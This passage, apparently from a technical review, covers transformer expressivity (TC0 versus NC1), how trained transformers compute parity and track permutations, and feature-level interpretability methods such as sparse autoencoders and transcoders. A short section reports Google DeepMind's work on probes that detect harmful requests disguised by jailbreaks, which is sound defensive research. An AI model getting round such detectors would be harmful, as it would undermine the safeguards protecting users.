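The combined effect is again one cycle through all five positions, 1→3→2→5→4→1. Renumbering the positions turns any such cycle into any other, so the same construction works at the next gate. OR gates can be built from AND and NOT gates. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n gives a list of length at most about n², which is polynomial.

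The AND construction can be repeated indefinitely only with five or more objects. With two, it fails immediately because σ and τ would have to be the same swap and everything would cancel. With three or four, it works at first, but after a few repetitions it can produce only the permutation that leaves every object in place.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision must fail to track five objects through long enough sequences. A transformer that succeeded at every length would put the problem, and everything else in NC1, in TC0. Extra layers would help, since the tree needs only logarithmically many. Mohri instead extends the transformer with a recurrence that multiplies a state vector by a matrix for each new token. A permutation of five objects can be written as such a matrix, and Mohri proves that the extended architecture can solve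 NC1-complete problems.

### Is the separation still unproved?

As of early December 2026, there was no known proof that TC0 and NC1 differ. Amiri and colleagues called this an unproven conjecture in 2025, but AI systems have since settled several old questions in complexity theory. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of theory results released in October, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a proof that parity is not in QAC0, a quantum counterpart of AC0. It lists nothing that separates TC0 from NC1. Later that month, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a separate conjecture about how fast algorithms can be, is false.

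The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November was closer to this subject, since it shows that certain algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers, are too weak to compute a certain function. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow explains that algebraic circuits could be much weaker than ordinary Boolean circuits, and that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

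Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that the methods used to prove lower bounds for AC0 cannot work for TC0 if TC0 contains strong enough cryptography. Still, the step needed to separate TC0 from NC1 may be small. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) wires to compute parity, with c ≈ 2.41. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem would separate the two classes if it held for every c greater than 1.

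Some limits on multi-layer transformers can be proved without the conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, study a task in which the network must apply L functions described in the input, using each result in the next step. They prove that a transformer with L layers and causal masking must grow in size as a power of the input length to do this, whereas one with L + 1 layers can be far smaller. The proof relies on causal masking, which prevents early tokens from adapting what they compute to later ones. A similar theorem for transformers without masking would bring a breakthrough in the theory of threshold circuits, so it will probably be hard to prove.

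### What the bounds mean for explanations

These theorems can rule out explanations of a trained network. If every head in a network attends to just one position, the network cannot be counting the ones in long strings. This could matter in practice, since Amiri and colleagues cite interpretability studies in which language models rely heavily on heads that focus on a few positions. No explanation that assigns the whole parity calculation to one layer of fixed size can be right for all string lengths.

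The theorems limit which *functions* a transformer can compute, and they allow parity, so they do not rule out the procedure that keeps a running bit. A fixed-depth network still cannot use this procedure on arbitrarily long strings, but showing this does not require circuit complexity, because the procedure needs about one layer per bit.

Even then, the exclusion applies only to long strings. A 60-layer network could keep a running bit through 61 bits, so a researcher who tests it on 20-bit strings cannot rule that out. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise note that their own bound does not prevent practical transformers from solving difficult problems on short inputs. Some theorems apply only to extremely long inputs. For two-layer networks, Chen, Peng and Wu's bound applies when the product of the number of heads, their dimension and the bits of precision is at most n^(1/256), where n is the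 input length. For a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06, so the theorem does not cover any realistic two-layer network at that length.

Different circuits in TC0 can also compute the same function. To find the parity of 10,000 bits, a threshold circuit could count all the ones at once. Alternatively, it could divide the string into 100 blocks, find the parity of each block by counting, and then count how many blocks are odd. Both designs have constant depth, but the first takes about 100 million wires and the second about one million. Only the second computes the parity of each block as an intermediate variable. A researcher who knows only that a network's function is in TC0 can't tell which intermediate variables to look for.

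More constructively, Merrill and Sabharwal propose threshold circuits as a language for describing the mechanisms that researchers extract from transformers. This language is well suited to mechanisms that count. A single threshold gate can check whether at least 3 of 5 bits are ones, whereas a two-level circuit of AND and OR gates needs ten ANDs, one for every set of three bits, and an OR. To check for at least 51 ones among 101 bits, the same two-level design would need about 2 × 10²⁹ AND gates. A threshold circuit can also accommodate both algorithmic and feature-level explanations, because the output of a gate is a property of the input, like a feature, and the wiring shows how later steps use it.

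In their proof, though, Merrill and Sabharwal replace each feed-forward layer with a huge table. The resulting threshold circuit would reproduce a trained transformer's behaviour, but a reader would learn very little from it. They did not provide a method for converting trained transformers into readable circuits.

A transformer's weights may not determine which algorithm it runs. Merrill and Sabharwal also construct a transformer that takes a description of a TC0 circuit and an input to that circuit, and computes the circuit's output. Its weights would be the same whichever of the two parity circuits for 10,000 bits it was given, so someone would need to see the prompt to know which procedure it was following.

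The bounds also don't predict what a transformer will learn in training. Merrill and Sabharwal propose using trained transformers to test a problem's complexity. If a transformer generalizes perfectly to harder instances of the problem, that is a hint that the problem is in TC0. A failure to generalize would be much weaker evidence that the problem is outside TC0, since transformers have trouble learning parity on long strings even though suitable weights exist.

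### Writing out intermediate steps

The TC0 bound applies to a network that answers directly. A language model can instead write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, and read them as new input. Each token it writes adds another pass through all the layers, so the number of operations it can do in sequence grows with the length of the text. If the number of written steps can be any polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. One such problem is tracking five objects, which the model can do by writing down the new arrangement after each move.

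For parity, a model could write out the running parity after each bit. Heads that each read a single position are then sufficient, because each new value depends only on the previous value and the next input bit. Amiri and colleagues prove that, with such heads, the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. With far fewer steps, fixing a small share of the input bits could determine every written token and the final answer. Flipping any one of the remaining bits would then change the parity but not the model's answer.

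Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and left out some of the running parities. The networks still succeeded when the text included about every third parity. A single layer with L written steps can solve Chen, Peng and Wu's task, which L layers cannot solve without written steps unless the layers are very large.

Writing out the steps also moves part of the algorithm from the activations into the text. A model that writes the running parity of 10110 only has to combine the last value it wrote with the next bit in each pass. A researcher who studied a single pass would find only this two-bit operation, and would have to follow the text across passes to see that the model was computing the parity of the whole string.

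## Which procedures do trained transformers learn for parity and state tracking?

Several settings of a transformer's weights compute parity, but training rarely produces one that works on long strings. Transformers trained on short strings usually fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks, which read a string one token at a time and carry a state forward, learn parity easily and still compute it correctly on strings longer than those in training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the transformers' difficulty by studying how small weight changes affect a transformer that computes parity correctly.

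### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer can compute highly sensitive functions of long strings only at sharp minima of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces by changing the weights. A minimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change reduces the loss any further. At a sharp minimum, small changes raise the loss steeply, so training has to find a much smaller region of weights than it would for a flat minimum, where small changes make little difference.

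In an attention head that averages over n positions, flipping one bit changes the result by only about 1/n. For parity, this small change must reverse the answer, so the network has to amplify it. It can use large weights or layer normalization. If the spread of a vector's entries is 0.001, layer normalization makes every difference between them a thousand times larger.

Hahn and Rofin call this amplification "blowup". They prove that the average squared blowup, multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the weights, must be at least about the function's average sensitivity divided by √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For parity, this bound grows like √n, so it is ten times as high for 10,000 bits as for 100. For majority, which is much less sensitive, the bound doesn't grow.

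Strong blowup is fragile because it requires the entries of a vector to be almost equal, and a small random change to the weights usually spreads them apart. The amplification then falls, and the network becomes much less sensitive to its input.

Hahn and Rofin define sharpness as the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. If the two answers are coded as −1 and +1, and the network's width is large and more than 12 times its number of layers, the sharpness for parity is at least close to 1 on long enough strings, however small the change to the weights. On such strings, a tiny change to the weights therefore does about as much damage, on average, as replacing every output with 0, which would also give a squared error of 1.

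Chiang and Cholak had seen this problem in one weight of their hand-built network. The theorem extends it to any transformer that computes parity, and also explains the failures on longer strings. If training on short strings brings the weights extremely close to a perfect solution, the remaining difference may be harmless at the training lengths, but it will cause wrong answers at some greater length.

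Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, and hardly rose with length. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not learn the function, so these measurements describe the solutions, not how often training finds one. The theorem doesn't cover how training proceeds, and it applies to very long strings and to transformers without causal masking.

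The difficulty disappears if the network writes out the running parity, because then no single step is very sensitive. Sharpness stayed low in this setting even for strings of about 300 bits.

### Predicting which tasks generalize to longer inputs

A second line of work uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that have a short program in a restricted version of RASP. The restriction matters because, as Hahn and Rofin point out, full RASP has a simple program for parity.

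According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), the standard version for this purpose is now C-RASP, or Counting RASP. A C-RASP program can count the positions where a condition holds and compare those counts. For example, it can compute majority by comparing the number of ones with the number of zeros. But it has no operation that tests whether a count is odd.

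*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner takes all the transformers that are correct on every input up to length n/2 and picks one that is nearly the simplest, by a measure that penalizes layers, heads, numerical precision and large weights. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer will also be correct on inputs up to length n, once n is large enough. Real training doesn't search this way, so how trained transformers generalize has to be tested.

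The largest such test is by Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They trained small GPT-2 models on 125 regular languages, sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. The models had to give the machine's state after every symbol. Training strings had up to 50 symbols, and test strings had up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP and fell rapidly for the others. The main results show the best successful run for each language, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes.

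Yang and colleagues also note that C-RASP contains no non-trivial finite groups. This excludes parity, whose two instructions, "flip" and "leave alone", form the smallest such group. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) suggests that a transformer can often represent tasks outside C-RASP, but that longer inputs require a larger model or larger weights, and that training tends to find a simpler solution that works only at the training lengths.

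In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small trained transformers into programs in a dialect of RASP, then removed the parts that made little difference to the output. They counted a program as faithful if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. Models that generalized to longer inputs often yielded short, readable programs, such as one that computes majority from token frequencies. The method did not work on models that failed to generalize.

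Those models may have no compact algorithm, as Huang and colleagues suggest, but the method could also have failed to find one. One step of the method replaces layer normalization with a linear operation, which works mainly for models that generalize. In a parity network that relies on strong blowup, this step would remove the amplification the algorithm needs.

### Parity of a hidden subset

Many papers on learning parity study a different problem, in which the answer is the parity of certain bits and the network has to discover which ones. If 16 of 30 bits matter, there are 145,422,675 possible subsets. On random strings, the parity of any wrong subset matches the right answer exactly half the time, even if the subset includes 15 of the 16 relevant bits, so a nearly correct subset is no more accurate than random guessing.

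Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, cite a proof that gradient-based training of limited precision fails on this problem when the subset makes up a fixed share of the string. With polynomially many examples and steps, it does no better than guessing. The proof depends on the subset being unknown, so it doesn't explain why whole-string parity is hard, since that task has no subset to find.

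The parity of a few bits is much easier, and transformers learn it well. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes small transformers that learned to compute the parity of neighbouring bits. In one such network, a second-layer neuron had an average activation of 1.00 when the parity was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0.

Transformers can learn parity over large subsets too if the training text includes intermediate steps. When the text gives the parity of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on, the network has to find only one new bit at each step. In two papers from 2026, training starts with these steps and gradually removes them until the network has to answer directly. The resulting networks use different algorithms.

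The first network, in *Learning through Internalization*, has one layer and computes

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d),

where the x's are the input bits, the w's are learned attention weights, and σ is a zigzag function that equals 0 at even whole numbers and 1 at odd ones. The paper proves that training finds whole-number weights that give the right parity for every input. These weights must be odd for the bits in the subset and even for all others. In the simplest case they are 1 and 0, and the sum is the number of ones in the subset. On 10110, with a subset of the first, third and fifth bits, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the output is 0. The written steps were running parities, but the final network adds up the bits all at once.

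Huang, Zhu and their co-authors trained a four-layer network to compute the parity of a subset of 16 bits in 30-bit strings. The written intermediate steps form a tree that gives the parities of eight pairs, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight, and finally of all 16 bits. All the steps are visible in the first stage of training, and each of three further stages blanks out one level of the tree. The final network reached 100% accuracy on validation data. At each layer, a position in the tree divides its attention between the two positions whose parities it combines. With bits coded as −1 and +1, the average of the two values is 0 if they differ and −1 or +1 if they match, and a fixed function converts this average into the parity of the pair.

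The researchers supplied much of each algorithm, so these results don't show that shallow transformers naturally count and deeper ones naturally build trees. In the one-layer network, training sets only the attention weights. The researchers fixed the zigzag function by hand, and it does the part that would be hard for an ordinary feed-forward layer. In the four-layer network, the attention mask limits each position in the tree to lower levels, and preset gates assign each level to its own layer. Training still had to find the right bits, but these constraints left little room for another procedure.

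*Learning through Internalization* also reports experiments with ordinary transformers whose feed-forward layers were trained as well. The tasks included whole-string parity and addition modulo other numbers, over 15 to 25 steps. Four-layer transformers failed when trained to answer directly. Gradually removing the written steps during training often worked, sometimes with only one layer, and making the network wider helped more than making it deeper. These results count against the idea that the network performs one written step per layer.

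However, as more steps were removed, these networks got worse at inputs whose totals differed from those in training, which is where a network that counts could go wrong. A random string of 25 bits contains between 6 and 19 ones 99.6% of the time, so a network could do very well in training without learning whether 3 or 22 is odd. The paper suggests that when training examples are uniformly random, a feed-forward layer has trouble learning to take the remainder of a sum of many tokens. For parity, deeper networks did better on inputs with unfamiliar totals.

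### Loops and shortcuts

A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on longer strings without more weights. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, trained one on the parity of strings of up to 21 bits and read its answer after one pass per bit. It was right on every 40-bit test string.

On the alternating string 0101…, the activations at the answer position moved through four clusters in a nearly fixed cycle. This fits the procedure that keeps a running bit, because the string's parity after each bit repeats the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0, which gives four combinations of current bit and running parity. Kaissis and colleagues replaced the network's output step with a table that assigned a parity to each cluster. The table was always right on new alternating strings and about 93% accurate on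 the ordinary 40-bit test set. The clusters therefore contain most of the information about the answer, but the experiment didn't test whether a 1 makes the network flip a stored value.

Ordinary transformers have a fixed number of layers, so for long inputs they need what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of steps it reproduces. Liu and colleagues show that many finite-state systems have shortcuts of constant depth. Their proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to break these systems down into counters that wrap around, like parity, and memory cells that can be overwritten. One layer can simulate either kind of part.

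Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on a wide variety of such systems and found that standard training produces shortcuts. These had poor accuracy on unusual inputs and unseen lengths. Networks trained to write out intermediate states, with a bias towards recent tokens, learned the step-by-step solution instead. A network that achieves high accuracy with few layers can't be computing one step per layer, but it could be using any of several shortcuts.

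### Four candidate algorithms for composing permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated which procedure language models learn. Their models read a sequence of permutations of three or five objects and had to give the objects' arrangement after every step.

This task includes computing parity. Any permutation can be built from swaps of two objects, and it is odd if this takes an odd number of swaps. A sequence of permutations has an odd combined effect exactly when it contains an odd number of odd permutations, so a network can find the parity of the arrangement by writing 1 for each odd permutation and 0 for each even one, then computing the parity of that bit string. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible arrangements, from 120 to 60 for five objects and from six to three for three objects.

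Li and colleagues considered four algorithms:

- The **sequential** algorithm applies one permutation per layer, like the procedure that keeps a running bit.
- The **parallel** algorithm finds the arrangement in a fixed number of layers. With three objects, every permutation is a rotation of a triangle, possibly combined with a flip. A flip reverses the direction of later rotations, so a network can use the parity of the flips to give each rotation a sign, and then add up the rotations modulo 3. For five objects, no such algorithm exists unless TC0 equals NC1.
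- The **associative** algorithm combines neighbouring blocks of permutations, as the tree network does for parity. After one layer, position 5 holds the combined effect of permutations 4 and 5. After two layers it covers permutations 2 to 5, and after three layers all five.
- The **parity-associative** algorithm first computes the parity of the arrangement in a fixed number of layers. It then finds out which of the remaining arrangements is right by combining blocks.

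To tell these apart, Li and colleagues worked out the pattern of probing and patching results that each predicts, called its algorithmic signature. For patching, they changed the first permutation in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to some position t, and checked whether the original answer came back. This shows how far information about the first permutation has moved by that layer. They also trained linear probes at each layer to predict the arrangement and its parity.

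| Algorithm | Positions that must be restored | Probe for the arrangement | Probe for its parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one more with each layer | improves linearly with depth | improves linearly, or not at all |
| Parallel | the whole sequence, after a fixed number of layers | perfect after a fixed number of layers | perfect after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | about twice as many with each layer | improves exponentially with depth | improves exponentially, or not at all |
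| Parity-associative | as for associative if the two answers have the same parity, otherwise as for parallel | improves exponentially with depth | perfect after a fixed number of layers |

### The two mechanisms that models learned

Li and colleagues generated one million different sequences of 100 permutations for each task and used 90% for training and 10% for analysis. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 models, models of other sizes, and models with random initial weights.

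Some models matched the associative signature and others the parity-associative one, with both three and five objects. Sometimes two models of different types had been trained identically except for the order of the data. Probing and patching always gave the same classification. Li and colleagues found no evidence for the sequential algorithm, which is unsurprising because Pythia-160M's 12 layers are too few to apply 100 permutations one layer at a time. Combining blocks takes only seven layers. They also found no evidence for the parallel algorithm, which is more informative because a transformer could have used it with three objects.

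In parity-associative models, a linear probe could recover the parity from fairly early layers. In associative models, it could do so only at the last layer or not at all, even though the arrangement determines the parity. A linear probe works only if a flat boundary separates the odd arrangements from the even ones. If six arrangements formed a hexagon with odd and even corners alternating, a straight line could separate any one corner from the rest, but no line could separate the odd corners from the even ones.

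The late layers of parity-associative models represented arrangements of three objects with a much simpler geometry. The six possible arrangements formed a triangular prism, with the three even ones at one end and the three odd ones at the other. One direction represented parity, and the other two represented which of three clusters the arrangement belonged to.

Parity-associative models also had attention heads in early layers that attend to odd permutations and mostly ignore even ones. Li and colleagues call these parity heads and found none in associative models. A network would need to pick out the odd permutations to count them, so parity heads are the best evidence here that trained transformers compute parity by counting.

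The attention pattern doesn't show how the model passes on the count, though. Attention weights add up to one, so a head that attended only to odd permutations and read the same value from each would give the same output for three of them as for four. For the output to depend on the count, the head must also attend to something else, such as the start token in Shaw and colleagues' hand-built program. A later layer would also have to work out whether the count is odd or even.

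The training set-up probably helped these models learn parity over 100 positions, even though Hahn and Rofin's theory implies that this is very hard. Each sequence came with 100 correct answers, one after every permutation, so the models always had short, easy cases to learn from. Hahn and Rofin's transformers received only one answer per string.

Li and colleagues stress that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient, which makes the signatures more useful for ruling out an algorithm than for confirming one. For example, a model that shows the associative signature may be running something other than the associative algorithm. The researchers expect the real mechanisms to be more complicated and to depend on other features of the input. The second half of the parity-associative algorithm is also only loosely specified. Models from different training runs seem to represent the remaining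 information differently, and the way they combine it appears brittle and may rely partly on memorization.

### Longer sequences and the choice of mechanism

Both types of model were almost perfect up to a cut-off close to the training length, then became much less accurate. Li and colleagues defined the cut-off as the length at which accuracy falls below 98%. In associative models, the cut-off was the same for the arrangement and its parity. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the arrangement right, as expected if they compute the two separately. Associative models generally handled longer sequences better.

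Parity-associative models first learned the parity for the whole training length, and only then the arrangement. Associative models improved at both together, and tended to converge faster and reach a lower loss. This difference appeared early enough for Li and colleagues to classify models after 10,000 training steps.

Architecture and initial weights influenced which mechanism a model learned much more than model size did. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

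Li and colleagues could also influence which procedure models learned by training them on an intermediate task. In one experiment, they first trained models to output only the parity of the arrangement, and then to output the arrangement itself. GPT-2 and Pythia models that started from random weights became parity-associative, as did Pythia models pretrained on text, which otherwise tended to become associative.

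A different intermediate task had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues generated documents from the six permutations of three objects, and certain permutations tended to occur together, as words on the same topic do in ordinary text. Models that first learned to predict the next permutation in these documents always became associative. When the documents were completely random, the proportions of the two mechanisms didn't change, so extra training on the same symbols did not by itself favor the associative mechanism.

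## What do feature-level methods find, and how are their claims tested?

Li and colleagues knew before probing their models that an arrangement and its parity mattered for the task. But nobody has a list of the relevant quantities for most of what a language model does. Feature-level methods try to produce such a list from the network itself, without labels, and researchers then work out what each entry means.

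### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out its two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of coefficients z, and a decoder turns these into an approximation of x:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

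x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

Training sets the matrix W_enc, the vectors b_enc and b_dec, and the dictionary directions d₁ to d_m. The coefficient z_j is the activation of feature j. The function f makes many coefficients exactly zero, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. Dictionaries are large. For example, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 directions for a layer with 2,304 numbers at each position in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B.

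Training minimizes the average, over many activation vectors, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the nonnegative coefficients, multiplied by a constant λ that researchers choose. A larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features at once and reconstruct x less accurately. The directions need a fixed length, because training could otherwise shrink the second term by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller. Several newer designs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

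With red at (1,0) and blue at (0,1), as before, the activation (1,1) could be red plus blue, with two coefficients of 1, or purple alone, with one coefficient of √2. Both reconstruct it perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for red plus blue and about 1.41λ for purple, so training favours purple. That is the right choice if the network treats purple as a property of its own, but training favours purple either way, because the objective doesn't include what later layers do with x.

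### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the network, while a transcoder describes how a layer transforms them. The transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output y from its input, so the first term of the objective becomes ‖y − ŷ‖². The encoder determines which inputs activate a feature, and the direction d_j determines what the feature adds to the output.

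Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder in 2025. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If several layers in a row strengthen the same property, a single feature can represent all of them.

Researchers use these features to build an attribution graph for a single prompt:

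1. They run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the scaling factors in its normalization layers.
2. They replace the output of each feed-forward layer with the transcoder's prediction plus the prediction's error, so that every activation keeps its original value.
3. They hold the attention weights and scaling factors fixed, so that the effects of active features on each other's inputs simply add up. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a later feature, the edge between them has a value of 1.
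4. They remove the features and edges that contribute little to the output.

The graph also has nodes for the input tokens, the output scores and the errors. A large error node marks a part of the calculation that the features don't cover. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information the heads moved between positions, but not why they attended to those positions.

### GPT-2 and the "greater-than" task

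In one well-studied test, GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced the model's ability to do this to particular components. They found feed-forward neurons that lower the scores of years before the one in the prompt and raise the scores of later years.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, studies the same behaviour with cross-layer transcoders. Goodfire trained them on 100 million tokens of web text, with 589,824 features across GPT-2's 12 layers. The best version averaged 79 active features and had a token accuracy of 59%, so it only partly reproduced GPT-2's predictions.

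The researchers built an attribution graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the 16 features that most influenced each of the ten highest-scoring outputs. They then ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different years. For each feature and possible answer, they multiplied the feature's activation by the sum of the directions it writes, then took the dot product of the result with the vector the model uses to score that answer. They also looked up where in ordinary text each feature was most active.

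| Feature | Input years that activate it | Answers it favours | Ordinary text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | no clear pattern | above 12, especially above 60 | just before the later years in a series, even in Roman numerals |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | about 10 to 30 | just before the larger numbers in a series |
| 349410 | only 11 | around 11 | just before numbers under 30 |
| 402486 | under 27 | low numbers | just before numbers under 31 |
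| 399423 | odd years | even numbers | just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons" |

Feature 425104 had the most influence on the answer 18. It raises the scores of high numbers almost regardless of the year in the prompt, so it would raise the score of 62 even when that year is 1790. Feature 349410 covers a single input year, and Goodfire compares such features to special-case lookups. Feature 402486 pushes the output in the wrong direction. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues described each do much more of the comparison, since the numbers whose scores they raise depend clearly on the input year.

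Feature 399423 distinguishes odd from even numbers. This is much easier than computing the parity of a bit string, because only the last digit matters. Goodfire suggests that the feature represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one case and "pros and cons" as another. It could equally be one direction with two unrelated uses. The evidence consists of examples and calculated contributions, so deciding between these readings would require an intervention. An ideal comparison would not use the feature, because 1713 is as good an answer as 1712, but it ranked sixth of 146 features for the answer 20.

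The two accounts may differ because the researchers chose their units differently. Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts, whereas Goodfire used a single prompt to select features, so its selection could include irrelevant features and narrow ones that matter only for 1711. Goodfire also points out that its calculation treats each feature in isolation, although features interact in the full model. The sparsity penalty could also split a single comparison into many special cases.

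### Reconstruction error

A common measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average activation vector. Researchers also put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

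An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder with dictionaries of exactly the right size. When all directions were equally common, three of the types reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found only three. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

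When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real networks, all four methods explained about 0.71 of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them very common ones. Apparently, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors about equally well, and training strongly rewards getting common features right but gives little reward for rare ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find a rare but dangerous property this way.

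### Descriptions, ablation and steering

Researchers usually describe a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. To test the description, they give it to a language model along with some new text, and ask the model to predict where the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good score shows that the description separates active from inactive contexts, but doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role. The score also depends on the comparison text. If a feature responds only to mentions of Colorado, the description "American place names" would score very well against random text, most of which contains no place names, and badly against passages about Utah.

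In an ablation, the researcher removes a feature's contribution by subtracting z_j d_j from the activations, and checks whether the output changes. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of d_j, for instance to make a model write about a certain topic. Both test causal influence, but they don't show that the network uses exactly d_j, because any direction that overlaps with one the network uses will have some effect. An intervention can also change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

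Korznikov and colleagues tested how much these measures depend on having learned the right features. They trained autoencoders on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but kept part of each autoencoder random. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to those values. In a third, the encoder's directions stayed random, which largely fixed in advance what would activate each feature.

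| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activations from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one property of a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Partly random directions still leave considerable room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a useful direction, and a trained encoder can learn when to activate even a completely random direction. But if an autoencoder with random parts scores almost as well as a fully trained one, the score is weak evidence that the fully trained one found the network's own features. This applies to the editing test too, so successful interventions don't settle whether it found them.

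### Google DeepMind's negative results

Another way to test features is to use them for a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests to a language model, including those disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They trained a probe on a small number of sparse-autoencoder features and compared it with an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations. The decisive test used new types of jailbreak, where they had expected the sparse probe to do better because a detector that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

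Smith and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder probes did worse than linear probes, which were very accurate and needed little compute. The features helped the team spot misleading patterns in its own data set, though simpler methods might have found those too. Other groups had published negative results on steering, on removing knowledge from models, and on other kinds of probing. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field and made fundamental work on them a lower priority.

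Their result fits two explanations. The autoencoder may have missed a concept that the model has, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe was combining many smaller ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* summarizes a separate project in which sparse-autoencoder probes did not consistently beat simpler methods. It adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

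Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, disagreed with DeepMind's interpretation. He argued that even a perfect list of the model's features might not help a sparse probe generalize, so the experiment tested an assumption about classifiers more than it tested the features. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been fine, but such a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

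Marks preferred tests in which a person uses the meaning of the features. In one of his projects, a classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. Researchers removed the features they judged to be about gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks took this as a sign that the task had been easier than expected, and became less confident that the method would work on harder versions. He still saw a conceptual case that interpretability could solve this kind of problem when almost no other technique could.

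### Structure in the data or variables in the model?

A more basic objection to decomposing activations is that they reflect the data researchers run through a network, including many patterns the network never uses. A method designed only to produce a compact description of the activations may capture those patterns instead of the variables the network uses in its calculation.

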